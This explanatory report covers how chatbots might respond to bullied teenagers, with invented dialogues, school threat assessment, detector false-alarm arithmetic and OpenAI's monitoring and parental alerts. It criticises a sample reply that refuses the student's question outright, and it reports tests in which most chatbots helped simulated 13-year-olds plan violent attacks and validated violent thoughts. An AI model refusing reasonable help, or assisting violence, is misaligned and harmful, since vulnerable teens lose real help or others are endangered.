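None of these studies followed bullied students to see whether those who confided in a chatbot were more or less likely to tell an adult later. Until one does, the safer design is a chatbot that is kind, is honest about its limits, and keeps bringing up other people the student could talk to. One practitioner interviewed by Cha and colleagues cautioned that a chatbot should be gentle when explaining its limits, because effectively saying "I'm not your friend, go away" could make a young person more anxious. It could instead say something like "I only know what you've told me, and I can't be at school with you," which is still honest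 and gives the student a reason to involve someone who can be there.

### A conversation with a 14-year-old

Owen, an invented 14-year-old, writes that two boys in his grade shove him into lockers and make fun of him every day. He asks how to fight back and adds, "don't tell me to tell a teacher."

A poor reply might go like this:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. Bullying is never okay, but violence is not the answer, so I can't help you fight back. I encourage you to talk to an adult you trust, such as a parent, teacher or school counselor. School staff are mandated reporters and required to help. You could also try ignoring the bullies, writing in a journal, joining a club or breathing deeply. You are not alone.

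The chatbot has refused to answer the student's question and given him the one piece of advice he ruled out, without asking why. It is also wrong about the law, since the duty to report abuse or neglect doesn't require staff to stop two boys from shoving a third.

It would be equally bad to reply "Fine, no teachers, I've got your back" and explain how to throw a punch. Owen might like that reply much better, but he would still be alone with two boys who enjoy hurting him.

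A better chatbot would begin with something short:

> Getting shoved and laughed at every day sounds miserable, and it makes sense you want to do something about it. I won't start by telling you to talk to a teacher. Are you hurt, or worried you'll get hurt tomorrow? What have you tried so far?

Owen answers that he has bruises on his arm. He did tell his homeroom teacher in October, but she told the boys off in front of the whole class, and they called him a snitch for weeks. He just wants them to be scared of him for once, and says he isn't planning anything. (If he were, the chatbot would need to respond to that first.) The chatbot replies:

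> You told someone, and then they took it out on you. No wonder you don't want to do it again. If they come at you tomorrow, I'd head toward other people, and I'd stay with a friend between classes if you can. I wouldn't hit them, because there are two of them and you could get hurt or suspended. I can't promise that telling another adult would fix this. It often helps, but sometimes nothing changes or it gets worse. Is there someone, maybe a relative, a coach or the counselor, who'd talk it over with you before doing anything?

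Owen mentions his aunt, who doesn't panic. The chatbot offers him a way to start:

> You could text her, "Can I talk to you about something at school? Please don't call anyone until we've talked." Then you could tell her about the shoving and show her the bruises. If she says to ignore the people doing it, you could say you've tried that and ask her to help you choose someone at school to tell. If it's still happening a week after that, it's time to tell someone else.

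The opening sentence acknowledges how he feels. Students in the Youth Voice Project named listening as one of the most helpful things an adult could do, which is some evidence for this approach. It is unclear whether acknowledgment means as much from a chatbot. One sentence is probably enough, because a paragraph of sympathy would delay the answer to his question.

Asking what he has tried is mainly a matter of professional judgment, but here it changes the rest of the conversation. Without asking, the chatbot wouldn't know that he told a teacher in October and it went badly, and it would probably recommend doing the same again. His answer also shows that he objects to teachers because of that experience, not out of stubbornness.

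He fears that an adult will embarrass him in public again. An adult who agrees to talk to him before acting makes that less likely, but a general assurance that "teachers want to help" doesn't address his fear. Schittenhelm and colleagues' survey on cybergrooming gives some indirect support for first addressing why a student stays silent.

The warning that telling may fail is based on the outcome surveys, which are better evidence than there is for the other steps. But we don't know how such a warning affects a student's decision. It may discourage some students, just as doctors who were honest about the limits of privacy persuaded fewer students to return than doctors who promised unlimited privacy. The warning probably won't discourage Owen much, because he already knows that telling can backfire. He would also have no reason to trust a chatbot that claimed otherwise.

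The advice against hitting the boys is common sense. The surveys show that telling bullies to stop often makes things worse, but they don't cover what happens to students who hit back. More evidence supports the advice about staying near friends, since students in the Youth Voice Project valued classmates who spent time with them or helped them get away.

Offering students a choice of adults follows helpline practice and what young people have said in interviews. One practitioner in Cha and colleagues' study liked a reply that named several people to talk to, pointing out that frightened children can't think clearly. Others complained that replies were too long, so three or four suggestions are probably enough.

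Helplines also draft the first sentence, and nobody has measured how much this helps. Owen loses nothing by having a draft, and he may find it easier to send a text than to start a conversation. He should change any wording that doesn't sound like him, or his aunt may wonder who wrote it.

Planning for an adult who does nothing is a matter of judgment, but the outcome figures show why Owen needs such a plan. If he expects his aunt to solve everything and she tells him to toughen up, he may decide that adults are useless. If he already knows whom to try next, he will be disappointed but can turn to that person. If he comes back to the chatbot, it should ask how the talk went. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory can carry relevant information from one conversation to another, so he wouldn't have to tell the whole story again.

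The student may also ask the chatbot not to tell anyone. It shouldn't agree, because it doesn't control what the company does with the conversation. It could say, "I can't promise that. I can't see who might read this chat, but I can help you decide who to talk to." He might stop talking after that answer, but a promise that turned out to be false would be worse.

### How hard to press

How hard a chatbot presses should depend on how dangerous the situation is. Three levels cover most cases:

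| What the student describes | What the chatbot does | How it might sound |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional teasing, or a single incident without injury | Suggests telling an adult | "Is there anyone you'd want to talk to about this?" |
| Bullying that has gone on for weeks, causes injury, or keeps the student from sleeping or going to school | Urges it | "This is too much to deal with alone. Who could you tell this week?" |
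| Suicidal thoughts, self-harm, sexual coercion or threats with a weapon | Insists, and gives crisis contacts | "This can't wait. Which adult can you get to right now?" |

The general idea agrees with OpenAI's principles and with the practice of helplines, which also treat serious danger differently. Where to draw the lines is a matter of judgment, and no experiment has compared different places to draw them.

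With mild bullying, the chatbot can mention once that the student could tell an adult, then help with whatever the student came to ask. Plenty of students deal with a few stupid remarks by themselves. If the chatbot treats a joke about a student's haircut as an emergency, she may not tell it when someone later starts shoving her.

Owen's bruises and the daily shoving put him in the second row. The chatbot should say plainly that it thinks he needs an adult, explain why, and come back to the subject if he changes it. It can accept "not today" without treating that as a permanent answer. Repeating "please talk to a trusted adult" is nagging, so each time the chatbot returns to the subject it should offer something new, such as a different adult, a text instead of a talk, or a friend who could go with him.

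In the third row, getting help comes before everything else the student asked about. Under Mock and colleagues' criteria, a chatbot must direct a teenager in immediate danger of suicide to a crisis line or emergency services in its very next reply, and must keep encouraging help until they are safe. Giving a number once and moving on doesn't earn full marks. If Owen wrote that everyone would be better off without him, the chatbot could reply:

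> I'm really glad you told me. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might do something tonight, call or text 988 now, and go to someone in the house you feel safe with. You don't have to explain it all. You can just show them this message.

(988 is the American crisis line, so the chatbot would need a different number elsewhere.)

Chatbots often miss less obvious signs of suicide risk. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots failed to respond properly in 52 percent of cases where a teenager showed such signs without mentioning suicide. When a teenager had recently self-harmed, they failed to check for injuries and suicidal thoughts about three-quarters of the time. These rates count a chatbot's worst performance in each situation, so the failure rate for a single conversation would be lower. If a bullied girl describes months of insults and then asks how many sleeping pills are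 dangerous, the chatbot should consider the two messages together, ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide, and not give her the number.

A chatbot shouldn't assume that a student who has cut herself wants to die. It should still ask about the injury and about suicidal thoughts, and insist that she tell an adult, because the wound may need treatment and she may know less about her own risk than she thinks.

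The chatbot should be just as firm about sexual coercion. Suppose a classmate threatens to post a nude photo of a girl unless she sends more. She may expect adults to blame her for the first one, so the chatbot should say that the threat is the classmate's fault and help her choose an adult to tell that day. It should also be careful how it describes any hotline. One of Cha and colleagues' practitioners thought that a child who didn't see her situation as violence would never call a service with "national sexual assault" in its name. "They help people whose photos someone is using against them" might work better, if it is true of the service.

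If a bully has a weapon at that moment, the student should get away and call the emergency number. If the bully has threatened to bring one on Monday, an adult and the school both need to know today. With a threat like this, the chatbot shouldn't ask the student to wait until they find the ideal person to tell.

A chatbot can insist that a student tell an adult without threatening to end the conversation. If it says "I can't talk to you until you tell someone," it is refusing to help when the student badly needs it. It can instead keep listening, help the student through the next few minutes, and ask again. If the student still says no, the chatbot can do little more by talking, and whether the company should step in is a separate question.

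### Pressing early or waiting

People disagree about how soon a chatbot should press a student to tell an adult when the bullying is worse than mild teasing but not an emergency. One reason to press early is that delay can do harm, since adults seem to have more trouble stopping bullying that has gone on for a long time. A question from someone who has noticed can also prompt a student to tell, as it did for Nina in Gansu, and a chatbot may be able to ask months before a parent can.

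A chatbot may also have only one chance to encourage a student to tell an adult. Owen might write to it once at midnight and never return, so it can't rely on having several weeks to build trust. Young people also tend to understate harm, as one of Cha and colleagues' practitioners observed, so what sounds like mild teasing may be more serious.

The argument for patience is that pressure can make the student leave the conversation. Someone who has just written "don't tell me to tell a teacher" has already said what will make him leave. If he does, the chatbot can't help him make a plan or notice that he is becoming suicidal. Practitioners liked replies that left room for the young person to keep talking, and one disliked "shoving different steps down their throat".

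Pressing can also lead a student to tell an adult before he has worked out which one to trust. If Owen gives in and tells the first adult he sees, and that adult laughs, he will have learned for a second time that telling an adult doesn't help. Taking a few days to choose between his aunt and the coach would do less harm, as long as nobody is in immediate danger.

The disagreement is partly about how many students stop talking when a chatbot presses them and how many tell someone as a result, which nobody has measured. Companies could find out more than outside researchers can by comparing different wordings and seeing how often young users leave or later mention having told somebody. Any such trial would need strict safeguards and couldn't include students in immediate danger.

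For now, the best compromise is for the chatbot to ask about injuries and safety in its first reply, then bring up adult help later in the same conversation. By the time the student has answered a question or two, the chatbot should have enough information to suggest a particular adult. The delay is only a few minutes, hardly long enough for the bullying to get worse, and it makes the chatbot much less likely to suggest something that has already failed.

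### When a parent isn't safe

Most children can tell a parent, but a chatbot can't assume that a particular child can. One practitioner objected to a reply that sent a hungry 12-year-old to a parent or guardian. If the family had no food because of an addiction, the child would in effect be telling an addicted parent that they were failing. In another case, one of Cha and colleagues' practitioners called it very dangerous to send a child to their mother, while another endorsed it. If professionals can't agree on what to advise from a single message, a chatbot shouldn't be confident either.

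Before recommending that a student tell a parent, a chatbot can ask, "What do you think would happen if your mom or dad found out?" The question is not an accusation, and the answers are often easy to tell apart. If the answer is "She'd cry and call the school," the parent might need some preparation. If it is "He'd take my phone," the student may be able to negotiate that punishment. If it is "He'd hit me for not fighting back," the chatbot shouldn't send the student to that parent.

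A gay student might answer that his parents would throw him out if they learned why he was being bullied, even though they could be kind about everything else. The chatbot should help him find an adult who can deal with the bullying without revealing his sexuality to his parents, and suggest that he tell that adult early on what to keep from them.

If a bullied student says that a parent hurts him, he needs help with more than the bullying. Under Mock and colleagues' criteria, a chatbot should take the disclosure seriously without blaming the teenager, check for immediate danger and suggest a realistic way for him to get protection. It also shouldn't make him responsible for confronting or rescuing anyone. A reply such as "Could you talk to your dad about how this makes you feel?" fails most of these criteria.

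A bullied student usually gets protection through an adult outside the home, such as a grandparent, a friend's mother, a school counselor or a doctor. A helpline may be the best start for a student who can't think of anyone, because its staff can talk through what would happen next. A student in immediate danger needs the emergency number.

When a student describes ordinary bullying by classmates, a chatbot has little reason to mention that school staff are mandated reporters of abuse, and the practitioner who thought mentioning it would frighten children was probably right. But if Owen says that his father hits him and the chatbot sends him to the school counselor without warning him that the counselor must report it, he may find out only when a child-protection worker visits, and he would have good reason to feel tricked.

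So the chatbot should tell the student about the reporting rule and explain what it is for: "If you tell the counselor that your dad hits you, she'll probably have to report it so that someone can check you're safe. You can ask her how that works before you tell her anything." Some students will decide to say nothing about home. The chatbot shouldn't respond by looking for an adult who won't report. A practitioner called a reply that did so "kind of harmful", because a small child can't judge whether a situation is safe enough to keep from the authorities.

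The parent may also see the conversation, since many young people use a shared family device. A chatbot can mention this briefly and suggest that the student continue from a phone at school or a friend's house. This may be the chatbot's most useful advice to a boy whose father hits him, though it would be poor advice for one who only wanted to hide a bad grade.

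## When does a bullied student's anger signal a risk of violence?

Anger at bullies is rarely a sign of danger on its own. Classmates had bullied most of the students who attacked American schools, but almost no bullied student attacks anyone. The risk becomes serious when a student intends to hurt a particular person and starts preparing to do it. Nobody can tell from anger alone whether a student has reached that point, so someone has to ask the student about any intentions and preparations.

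### What school attackers had in common

The most detailed evidence comes from *Protecting America's Schools* (2019), a U.S. Secret Service study of 41 attacks at American schools from 2008 to 2017. The agency studies planned attacks to learn how to prevent them. Its researchers looked closely at 35 of the attackers. Classmates had bullied 28 of them (80 percent), and in 20 cases the bullying had gone on for weeks, months or years. Only 12 had talked openly about it.

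Some attackers had asked adults for help. One 16-year-old told a teacher, who told him to "man up". His mother phoned the school, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone there did anything. After he got into a fistfight with his bullies, the school suspended him. He later shot and injured a classmate and a teacher. A 13-year-old who attacked classmates with a knife had gone to the school nurse and the guidance counselor, but nothing improved. Adults had a chance to help both boys, though a better response might not have prevented either attack.

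The 80 percent figure is the share of attackers who had been bullied, but a teacher or a chatbot needs to know what share of bullied students attack. If the same percentage applied to all 41 attacks, about 33 bullied students attacked a school in ten years, or roughly three a year, while millions of American students report bullying every year.

Bullying seems to have been more common among the attackers than among other students. The Secret Service says that between a quarter and a third of all American students report being bullied. But investigators examined the attackers' whole lives, while surveys usually cover a single school year, so the real difference may be smaller than it looks.

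The researchers found no profile of a school attacker. Twenty-nine of the 35 attackers had at least one friend, about a third were doing well in class, and 13 had bullied others. All 35 had behaved in ways that worried somebody or should have, but the study didn't compare them with angry students who never hurt anyone, many of whom would probably have shown some of the same behavior.

The attackers' earlier statements are a more useful signal. Twenty-seven of them (77 percent) had threatened their target or told someone they intended to attack, which is called leakage. In 23 of the attacks, at least one such statement or other threatening behavior got no response. Some classmates thought the attacker was joking, some believed they had calmed him down, and others were afraid of him. Classmates told a parent or staff member in only eight cases.

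Prevention failed in all of these cases. A companion study, *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), looked at 67 plots that someone stopped. The psychologist Dewey Cornell cites several other studies of school shootings that were prevented because students reported a threat and the authorities investigated it. Plots like these are usually discovered because someone talks, which is partly why schools have set up anonymous tip lines. But a study of stopped plots can't include the ones nobody heard about, so it may make leakage look more common than it is.

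### How schools sort threats

Schools can't treat every threat as a planned attack, because teenagers say "I'm going to kill you" over things like video games. Cornell and his colleagues at the University of Virginia developed the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines, or Virginia model, to separate transient threats, which express anger, frustration or humor without real intent to harm, from substantive threats, which pose a continuing risk. A student who yells "I'd like to kill that jerk" and apologizes ten minutes later has made a transient threat. A threat is probably substantive if a student says "I'll get you next time" after a fight and refuses to settle the dispute.

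Cornell (2020), in *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)*, sets out five steps:

1. **Find out what happened.** The team writes down the exact words and usually interviews the student, the intended victim and any witnesses. It asks what the student meant and what was going on at the time. If he expressed no intent to harm anyone, there was no threat, although his anger may still need attention.
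2. **Try to resolve it as transient.** If the student takes the threat back, or gives a convincing explanation or apology, the assessment ends here. If the team is unsure, it treats the threat as substantive.
3. **Respond to a substantive threat.** The team warns the intended victim and both sets of parents, takes precautions and looks for a way to resolve the conflict. A threat to hit or fight someone is "serious" and goes no further than this step.
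4. **Investigate a very serious threat.** This means a threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone. A mental health professional interviews the student to find out what help he needs and what problem lies behind the threat, while the police look for signs of planning. The team then writes a safety plan.
5. **Follow the plan.** The team stays in touch with the student and changes whatever isn't working.

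No one should assess alone whether a bullied student's anger signals a risk of violence, because a counselor, a principal and a police officer will each know different things. Cornell (2025) gives this advice as "No Lone Rangers!" in *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment*.

The model suits bullied students because staff who use it look for the problem behind the threat. If a boy threatens three classmates who have been posting clips of him, staff treat the clips as part of the case. If the school only suspends him, the clips stay online and he goes home angrier.

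In a randomized trial at 40 schools, half got the training immediately and the other half got it a year later. During that year, 201 students made threats. Those at the trained schools were about four times as likely to get counseling, two and a half times as likely to have a meeting with their parents, and a third as likely to get a long suspension. In a separate comparison without random assignment, students at schools using the model also reported less bullying and were more willing to seek help for it.

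The trial measured how schools treated students, and was far too small to show whether the model prevents serious violence. Kerere, Cornell and colleagues examined 14,126 cases in Florida in *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2025), and 38 of them ended in a serious injury. At that rate, the expected number of such cases among the trial's 201 students is about 0.5. Cornell also helped carry out many of the studies of his own model, including the trial.

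Sorting threats into substantive and transient does seem to separate higher risks from lower ones. In Florida, 10.9 percent of all cases led to an attack. The rate was about a third for substantive threats and less than a tenth for transient ones. "Attack" is a broad term here. *BTAM*, a review for the research organization CNA (Daviess, 2026), describes a five-state study in which students carried out 177 attacks after an assessment. Nobody was hurt in 102 of them, and seven caused serious injuries.

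Those rates are hard to interpret, because schools take precautions against substantive threats. A third of the students who made such threats attacked someone anyway, and more might have done so without the precautions. Staff may also have noticed and recorded more scuffles among students they were already watching.

In a study of 844 cases, trained raters agreed only 70 percent of the time on whether a threat was transient or substantive. Teams can also misjudge the risk. Daviess describes a Denver-area student whose school rated him a low risk despite his history of threats. In 2013 he killed another student and himself.

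Most American schools now have some form of threat assessment. In a report quoted in American School & University's *Upgrading Security*, the Secret Service and RAND call the practice "nearly ubiquitous" and say the main challenge is doing it well and consistently. A chatbot can therefore often suggest an adult who has access to a trained team.

### Warning signs

Six signs deserve attention, but all of them can have innocent explanations:

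| Sign | What else it might mean |
|---|---|
| A fixed grievance that the student returns to constantly | The bullying hasn't stopped |
| A named target | He is naming the person who hurts him |
| Preparation for violence | He is researching a story or a class project |
| Access to weapons | His family hunts |
| A deadline | He is dreading a game or a presentation |
| Despair | He is depressed and has no wish to hurt anyone |

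The signs matter more in combination. A boy who names his bully is only describing what happened to him. If he also has a date in mind for an attack and is preparing for it, an adult needs to know today. Researchers have not found a reliable way to combine the signs into a score, and the Secret Service and the FBI have both warned schools against checklists meant to identify violent students.

Despair is the easiest sign to overlook when everyone is worried that the student will hurt his bullies. Nineteen of the 35 attackers the Secret Service studied had talked about suicide or self-harm, or had done something related to it. Despair is much more often a danger to the student himself than to others, so anyone who asks him about either kind of harm should ask about both.

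There may also be little time to act. Nineteen of the attackers had made a threat or announced their intention in the two days before the attack. Most of the guns came from the home of a parent or another close relative, so an adult at home may be able to remove the gun in a few minutes, long before a school team could meet.

A missing sign doesn't prove that a student is safe, since a student who doesn't mention a date for an attack may still have one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company's rules for contacting the police are flexible because a user may never mention the target, the means and the timing.

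### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a million angry teenagers write to chatbots and that ten of them will attack somebody. Suppose also that a detector uses their messages to correctly classify 99 percent of those who will attack and 99 percent of those who won't. (All these numbers are invented.)

It will probably catch all ten dangerous teenagers. But it will also flag 1 percent of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 people. Of the 10,010 teenagers it flags, only about one in a thousand is dangerous:

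(0.99 × 10) ÷ (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990) ≈ 0.001

Harmless teenagers outnumber dangerous ones by 100,000 to one, so even a well-made detector with a tiny error rate among the harmless would raise far more false alarms than there are dangerous teenagers. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a detector, because one that never flagged anyone would be right 99.999 percent of the time and miss every dangerous teenager.

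Further questions and human review can improve the odds. Assume that each extra check clears nine in ten of the harmless teenagers who are left, but also wrongly clears about one in ten of the dangerous ones:

| After this check | Harmless teenagers still flagged | Dangerous teenagers still flagged | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags a message | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
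| The chatbot asks what the teenager meant | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 112 |
| A trained person reads the whole conversation | 100 | 8 | 1 in 14 |
| A school team talks to the teenager and people who know him | 10 | 7 | 7 in 17 |

By the end, nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct, but the system has missed three of the ten dangerous teenagers. Any system that tries to spare harmless teenagers a visit from the police will miss some dangerous ones, and promising otherwise is dishonest.

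The table's figures are also optimistic. A detector that is right 99 percent of the time would be far better than trained school staff, who classified about 75 percent of practice threats correctly after a one-day workshop, according to Cornell. The checks also help this much only if each one adds new information. If a detector mistakes song lyrics for a threat, a reviewer who sees the same three lines may repeat the mistake, but a teacher who knows the boy writes songs would recognize them as lyrics.

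How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Asking 10,000 teenagers "Are you thinking about hurting someone?" does little harm and may help some who are miserable but not violent. Sending police officers to 10,000 homes would do serious harm. A weak signal can therefore justify a question from the chatbot, but telling anyone else requires a much stronger one.

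Actual threats are also much stronger evidence of a risk of violence than the anger in this example. In the Florida threat cases, about one student in 370 went on to cause a serious injury, compared with one in 100,000 of the hypothetical teenagers. The two rates measure different things, but they show why a stated threat needs more attention than anger alone.

### Can AI tell a plan from a story or a joke?

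AI systems can find violent language fairly well, but they are less reliable at judging what the writer means by it. Recognizing a threatening text is also easier than knowing whether its author will act. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) trained three small language models to spot life-threatening messages. The models did better than older methods, and two performed strongly even when such messages were rare in the data.

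*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from real conversations, provided by 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. An AI model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts. Two researchers read all 133 and agreed with the model on 82 (62 percent). The researchers had revised the model's instructions several times to help it separate role-play from sincere statements, but they say it still made mistakes.

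Sixty-two percent is much better than one in a thousand, but these users were in serious trouble, so a larger share of the same model's alarms would be false among ordinary teenagers. Violent thoughts are also far more common than attacks. None of the users whose ages the researchers knew was under 30, and many users had delusions, so their messages may not resemble those of a bullied 14-year-old.

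People also often disagree about what counts as violent, according to *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025), which warns that language models miss the offline context of what people write. Even when models in *Words Like Knives* (2025) were told the history between two people, they made little use of it when judging how harmful a remark was. They scored between 38 and 53 out of a perfect 100. That test covered hurtful speech between people who know each other, which is closer to bullying than to planned attacks.

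Chatbots have improved quickly since some of this research, and newer ones will probably be better at recognizing sarcasm and fiction. But even a better chatbot can't know whether there is a gun in the house unless someone tells it.

A single message is weak evidence that a student is planning violence. In a TechCentral.ie article prompted by the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist working out a murder from someone planning one. He thinks a credible threat shows only in patterns across several sessions. A student who asks when the gym is empty may just want to practice without an audience. The question is more worrying if he spent the previous three nights writing about getting revenge on one boy.

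Earlier chats can also suggest that a student is not a risk. If they show that a girl has been writing a thriller since September, a violent paragraph in November is probably part of the story. But if children in a family share a tablet, one may have written the thriller and another the angry message. A student who uses a chatbot without an account may leave no earlier chats to check.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that changes meant to help ChatGPT notice patterns improved safe responses about harm to others by 16 percent in long conversations, compared with 50 percent for suicide and self-harm. When the signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses about harm to others improved by 52 percent. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 52 percent improvement could mean going from 20 safe responses in 100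 to about 30, or from 60 to about 91. The tests measured whether ChatGPT replied safely, which it can do without knowing whether the user is dangerous.

### Owen's anger, one signal at a time

Owen, the invented 14-year-old with bruises on his arm, has told the chatbot that he wants the two boys to be scared of him for once, and that he isn't planning anything. A school team using the Virginia model would probably not count this as a threat. The chatbot should keep helping him stay safe tomorrow and text his aunt. If it responds to his honesty with a warning about violence, he will learn to leave things out.

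No experiment has tested what a chatbot should do as the signs get worse. The steps below are based on threat assessment and on how counselors ask about suicide.

**He keeps returning to revenge.** A week later Owen writes that he hasn't texted his aunt. He lies awake picturing one of the boys, Kyle, on the ground crying. He now has a named target and a grievance he can't put down, so the chatbot should ask directly:

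> Being shoved around every day and then lying awake thinking about it sounds exhausting. Are you thinking about actually hurting Kyle? Are you having any thoughts of hurting yourself?

Asking is unlikely to put the idea in his head, since he raised it himself. Moore, Anthis and colleagues cite research suggesting that talking about thoughts of harming themselves or others can help patients. Some chatbots already ask this kind of question about suicide. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), researchers posed as a suicidal teenage girl, and both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked about her intentions in their first reply.

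If Owen answers, "No, I'd never do it, I just hate him," the chatbot can believe him for now and go back to discussing which adult to tell. It has only his word, though, so it should remember the answer and ask again if something changes. If he says "I don't know," the chatbot shouldn't treat that as a no. It should ask what he has thought of doing and urge him to talk to his aunt that evening.

Owen might instead say that it is for a short story. The chatbot can help with a story about a bullied boy's anger, but it should suggest changing Kyle's name and should leave out anything that would work as instructions. It can also mention that the boy in the story sounds a lot like Owen.

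**He asks for help hurting Kyle.** The chatbot should refuse that part and keep talking:

> I won't help you hurt him, but I want to help you get through this. Did something happen today? Is there a weapon you could get to, at home or anywhere else?

If the chatbot ends the conversation here, Owen still has the idea and has lost a listener who was telling him not to act on it. But sympathizing with him without opposing the idea is worse. In the conversations that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied, chatbots validated the feelings behind violent thoughts in about 60 percent of cases and discouraged violence in only 17 percent.

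Many chatbots have failed to refuse requests for help planning violence. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. ASIS International reported that eight of the ten helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses, and that only Claude consistently discouraged them, doing so in 76 percent of its responses. Companies have released newer models since then, so these rates may have changed.

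The refusal should also cover later questions that look harmless. If Owen asks ten minutes later which way Kyle walks home, the chatbot shouldn't help him work it out, although it might give another student directions. It should now press Owen to speak to an adult tonight, and offer to help him word the first sentence.

**He has a weapon and a day.** Owen writes that his father keeps a gun in the closet and that after Friday none of this will matter. He could mean that he will shoot Kyle, himself or both. The chatbot doesn't need to find out which before it acts:

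> I'm taking this seriously, and it can't wait until Friday. Stay away from the gun. Go to an adult in the house you feel safe with right now, and show them what you just wrote. Ask them to take the gun out of the house or lock it up where you can't get to it. If you're alone, or you think you might hurt Kyle or yourself, call 911. You can call or text 988 too.

If he has no safe adult at home, the chatbot should tell him to call 911.

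Owen may then write, "Relax, I was kidding." The chatbot can say it hopes so, but it should still ask him to show someone the message and get the gun locked away, because several classmates of real attackers also thought the attackers were joking. If Owen was joking, he will have an awkward evening, but the gun will be stored more safely.

Whoever Owen tells should also hear about the shoving, the bruises and what happened when he told his teacher in October, so the adults deal with the bullying as well as the threat. The chatbot can help him put all of it in one message.

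## What do AI companies do when a young user's chat signals danger?

OpenAI and Meta alert parents about suicide and self-harm, but only if the parent's account is connected to the child's. OpenAI also alerts these parents about disordered eating and violence, and it contacts the police when it believes a user is about to hurt someone. Neither company lists being bullied as a reason to alert anybody.

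### How OpenAI handles a flagged chat

Software makes the first selection because OpenAI's staff couldn't read every conversation. OpenAI says the software includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threats and harmless talk), reasoning models and blocklists. It examines what people write and how they use their accounts.

Trained staff then read the chats the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns over time. A school's threat assessment team would also talk to the student and his teachers, but OpenAI doesn't mention doing either. A reviewer can dismiss the case, send it for closer review or decide that the user has broken OpenAI's rules. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, but a stranger may still read a student's account of a beating if the software flags it.

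When a user has broken a rule serious enough for a ban, OpenAI tries to close the account immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user gets an email with the reason and a link to appeal, according to an OpenAI help page. Discussing a sensitive topic isn't enough on its own for a permanent closure.

OpenAI doesn't tell anyone else about most bans, but if the banned user is a teenager with a linked parent, it may alert the parent. OpenAI can also alert parents about self-harm without banning the teenager. When its software finds signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the case. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) conceded that some of these alerts would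 be false alarms, but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent.

OpenAI investigates further when a case suggests serious harm in the real world. Staff rate the overall risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The threshold for notifying the police is higher than the threshold for a ban, so OpenAI can ban a user without reporting him, as happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

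In September 2025, OpenAI was still working out when to call emergency services for teenagers in danger of suicide. It gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it couldn't reach a parent.

### What parents learn about violence

On July 13, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would tell parents when it banned a teenager whose account was linked to theirs for violent activity. The announcement is in an update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of OpenAI's page on parental controls. Before then, a parent might never have learned that their child had lost an account for threatening a classmate. OpenAI doesn't intend the alerts to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, abstract questions or general anger, so a student who writes that he hates his bullies shouldn't set one off.

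Three days later, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) gave the reasoning. Parents would know something serious had happened, while their teenager would keep some privacy. OpenAI had consulted Moonshot, a company that works to prevent online violence. Moonshot's founder called notifying a parent "a critical first step" toward early help.

The parent doesn't learn much from the alert. In the example described in Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, the parent first sees that there is an "important update" about the child's account, then clicks for more and reads that OpenAI has deactivated it for breaking the rules on acts of violence. She doesn't see the conversation and can't get a transcript from OpenAI's support staff, so she has to ask her son what he wrote or whom it was about.

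OpenAI's current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, advises parents who get an alert to ask about their teenager's immediate safety and listen without judgment. This is good advice, but a parent who has just read the words "acts of violence" may find it hard to follow.

OpenAI went further on October 30. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. If the account belongs to a teenager, OpenAI plans to tell the parents. According to the help page, OpenAI may also alert parents after ChatGPT ends even one chat over a serious concern about violence. OpenAI is introducing these alerts gradually, and voice conversations can't trigger them.

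A parent who gets an alert can take over when the chatbot stops a conversation, but nobody takes over for a teenager with no linked parent. Still, stopping a conversation that keeps reinforcing a fixation may be better than letting it continue. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that teenagers can still use ChatGPT to prevent or calm violence and to reach a trusted adult.

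It is also unclear how much human review comes before an alert about violence. An older help page, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, said that trained reviewers assessed conversations about violence as well as self-harm. The current page says that specially trained people review conversations before alerts about self-harm and disordered eating go out, but that alerts about violence "may follow a different review process". Since ChatGPT can end a chat automatically, some alerts about violence may go out before anyone has read the conversation. If so, they would probably include more false alarms.

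### Which teenagers the alerts cover

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions within ordinary ChatGPT, on August 18, 2026. OpenAI turns them on automatically for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes study tools, break reminders, stronger limits on harmful content and new parental alerts about eating disorders.

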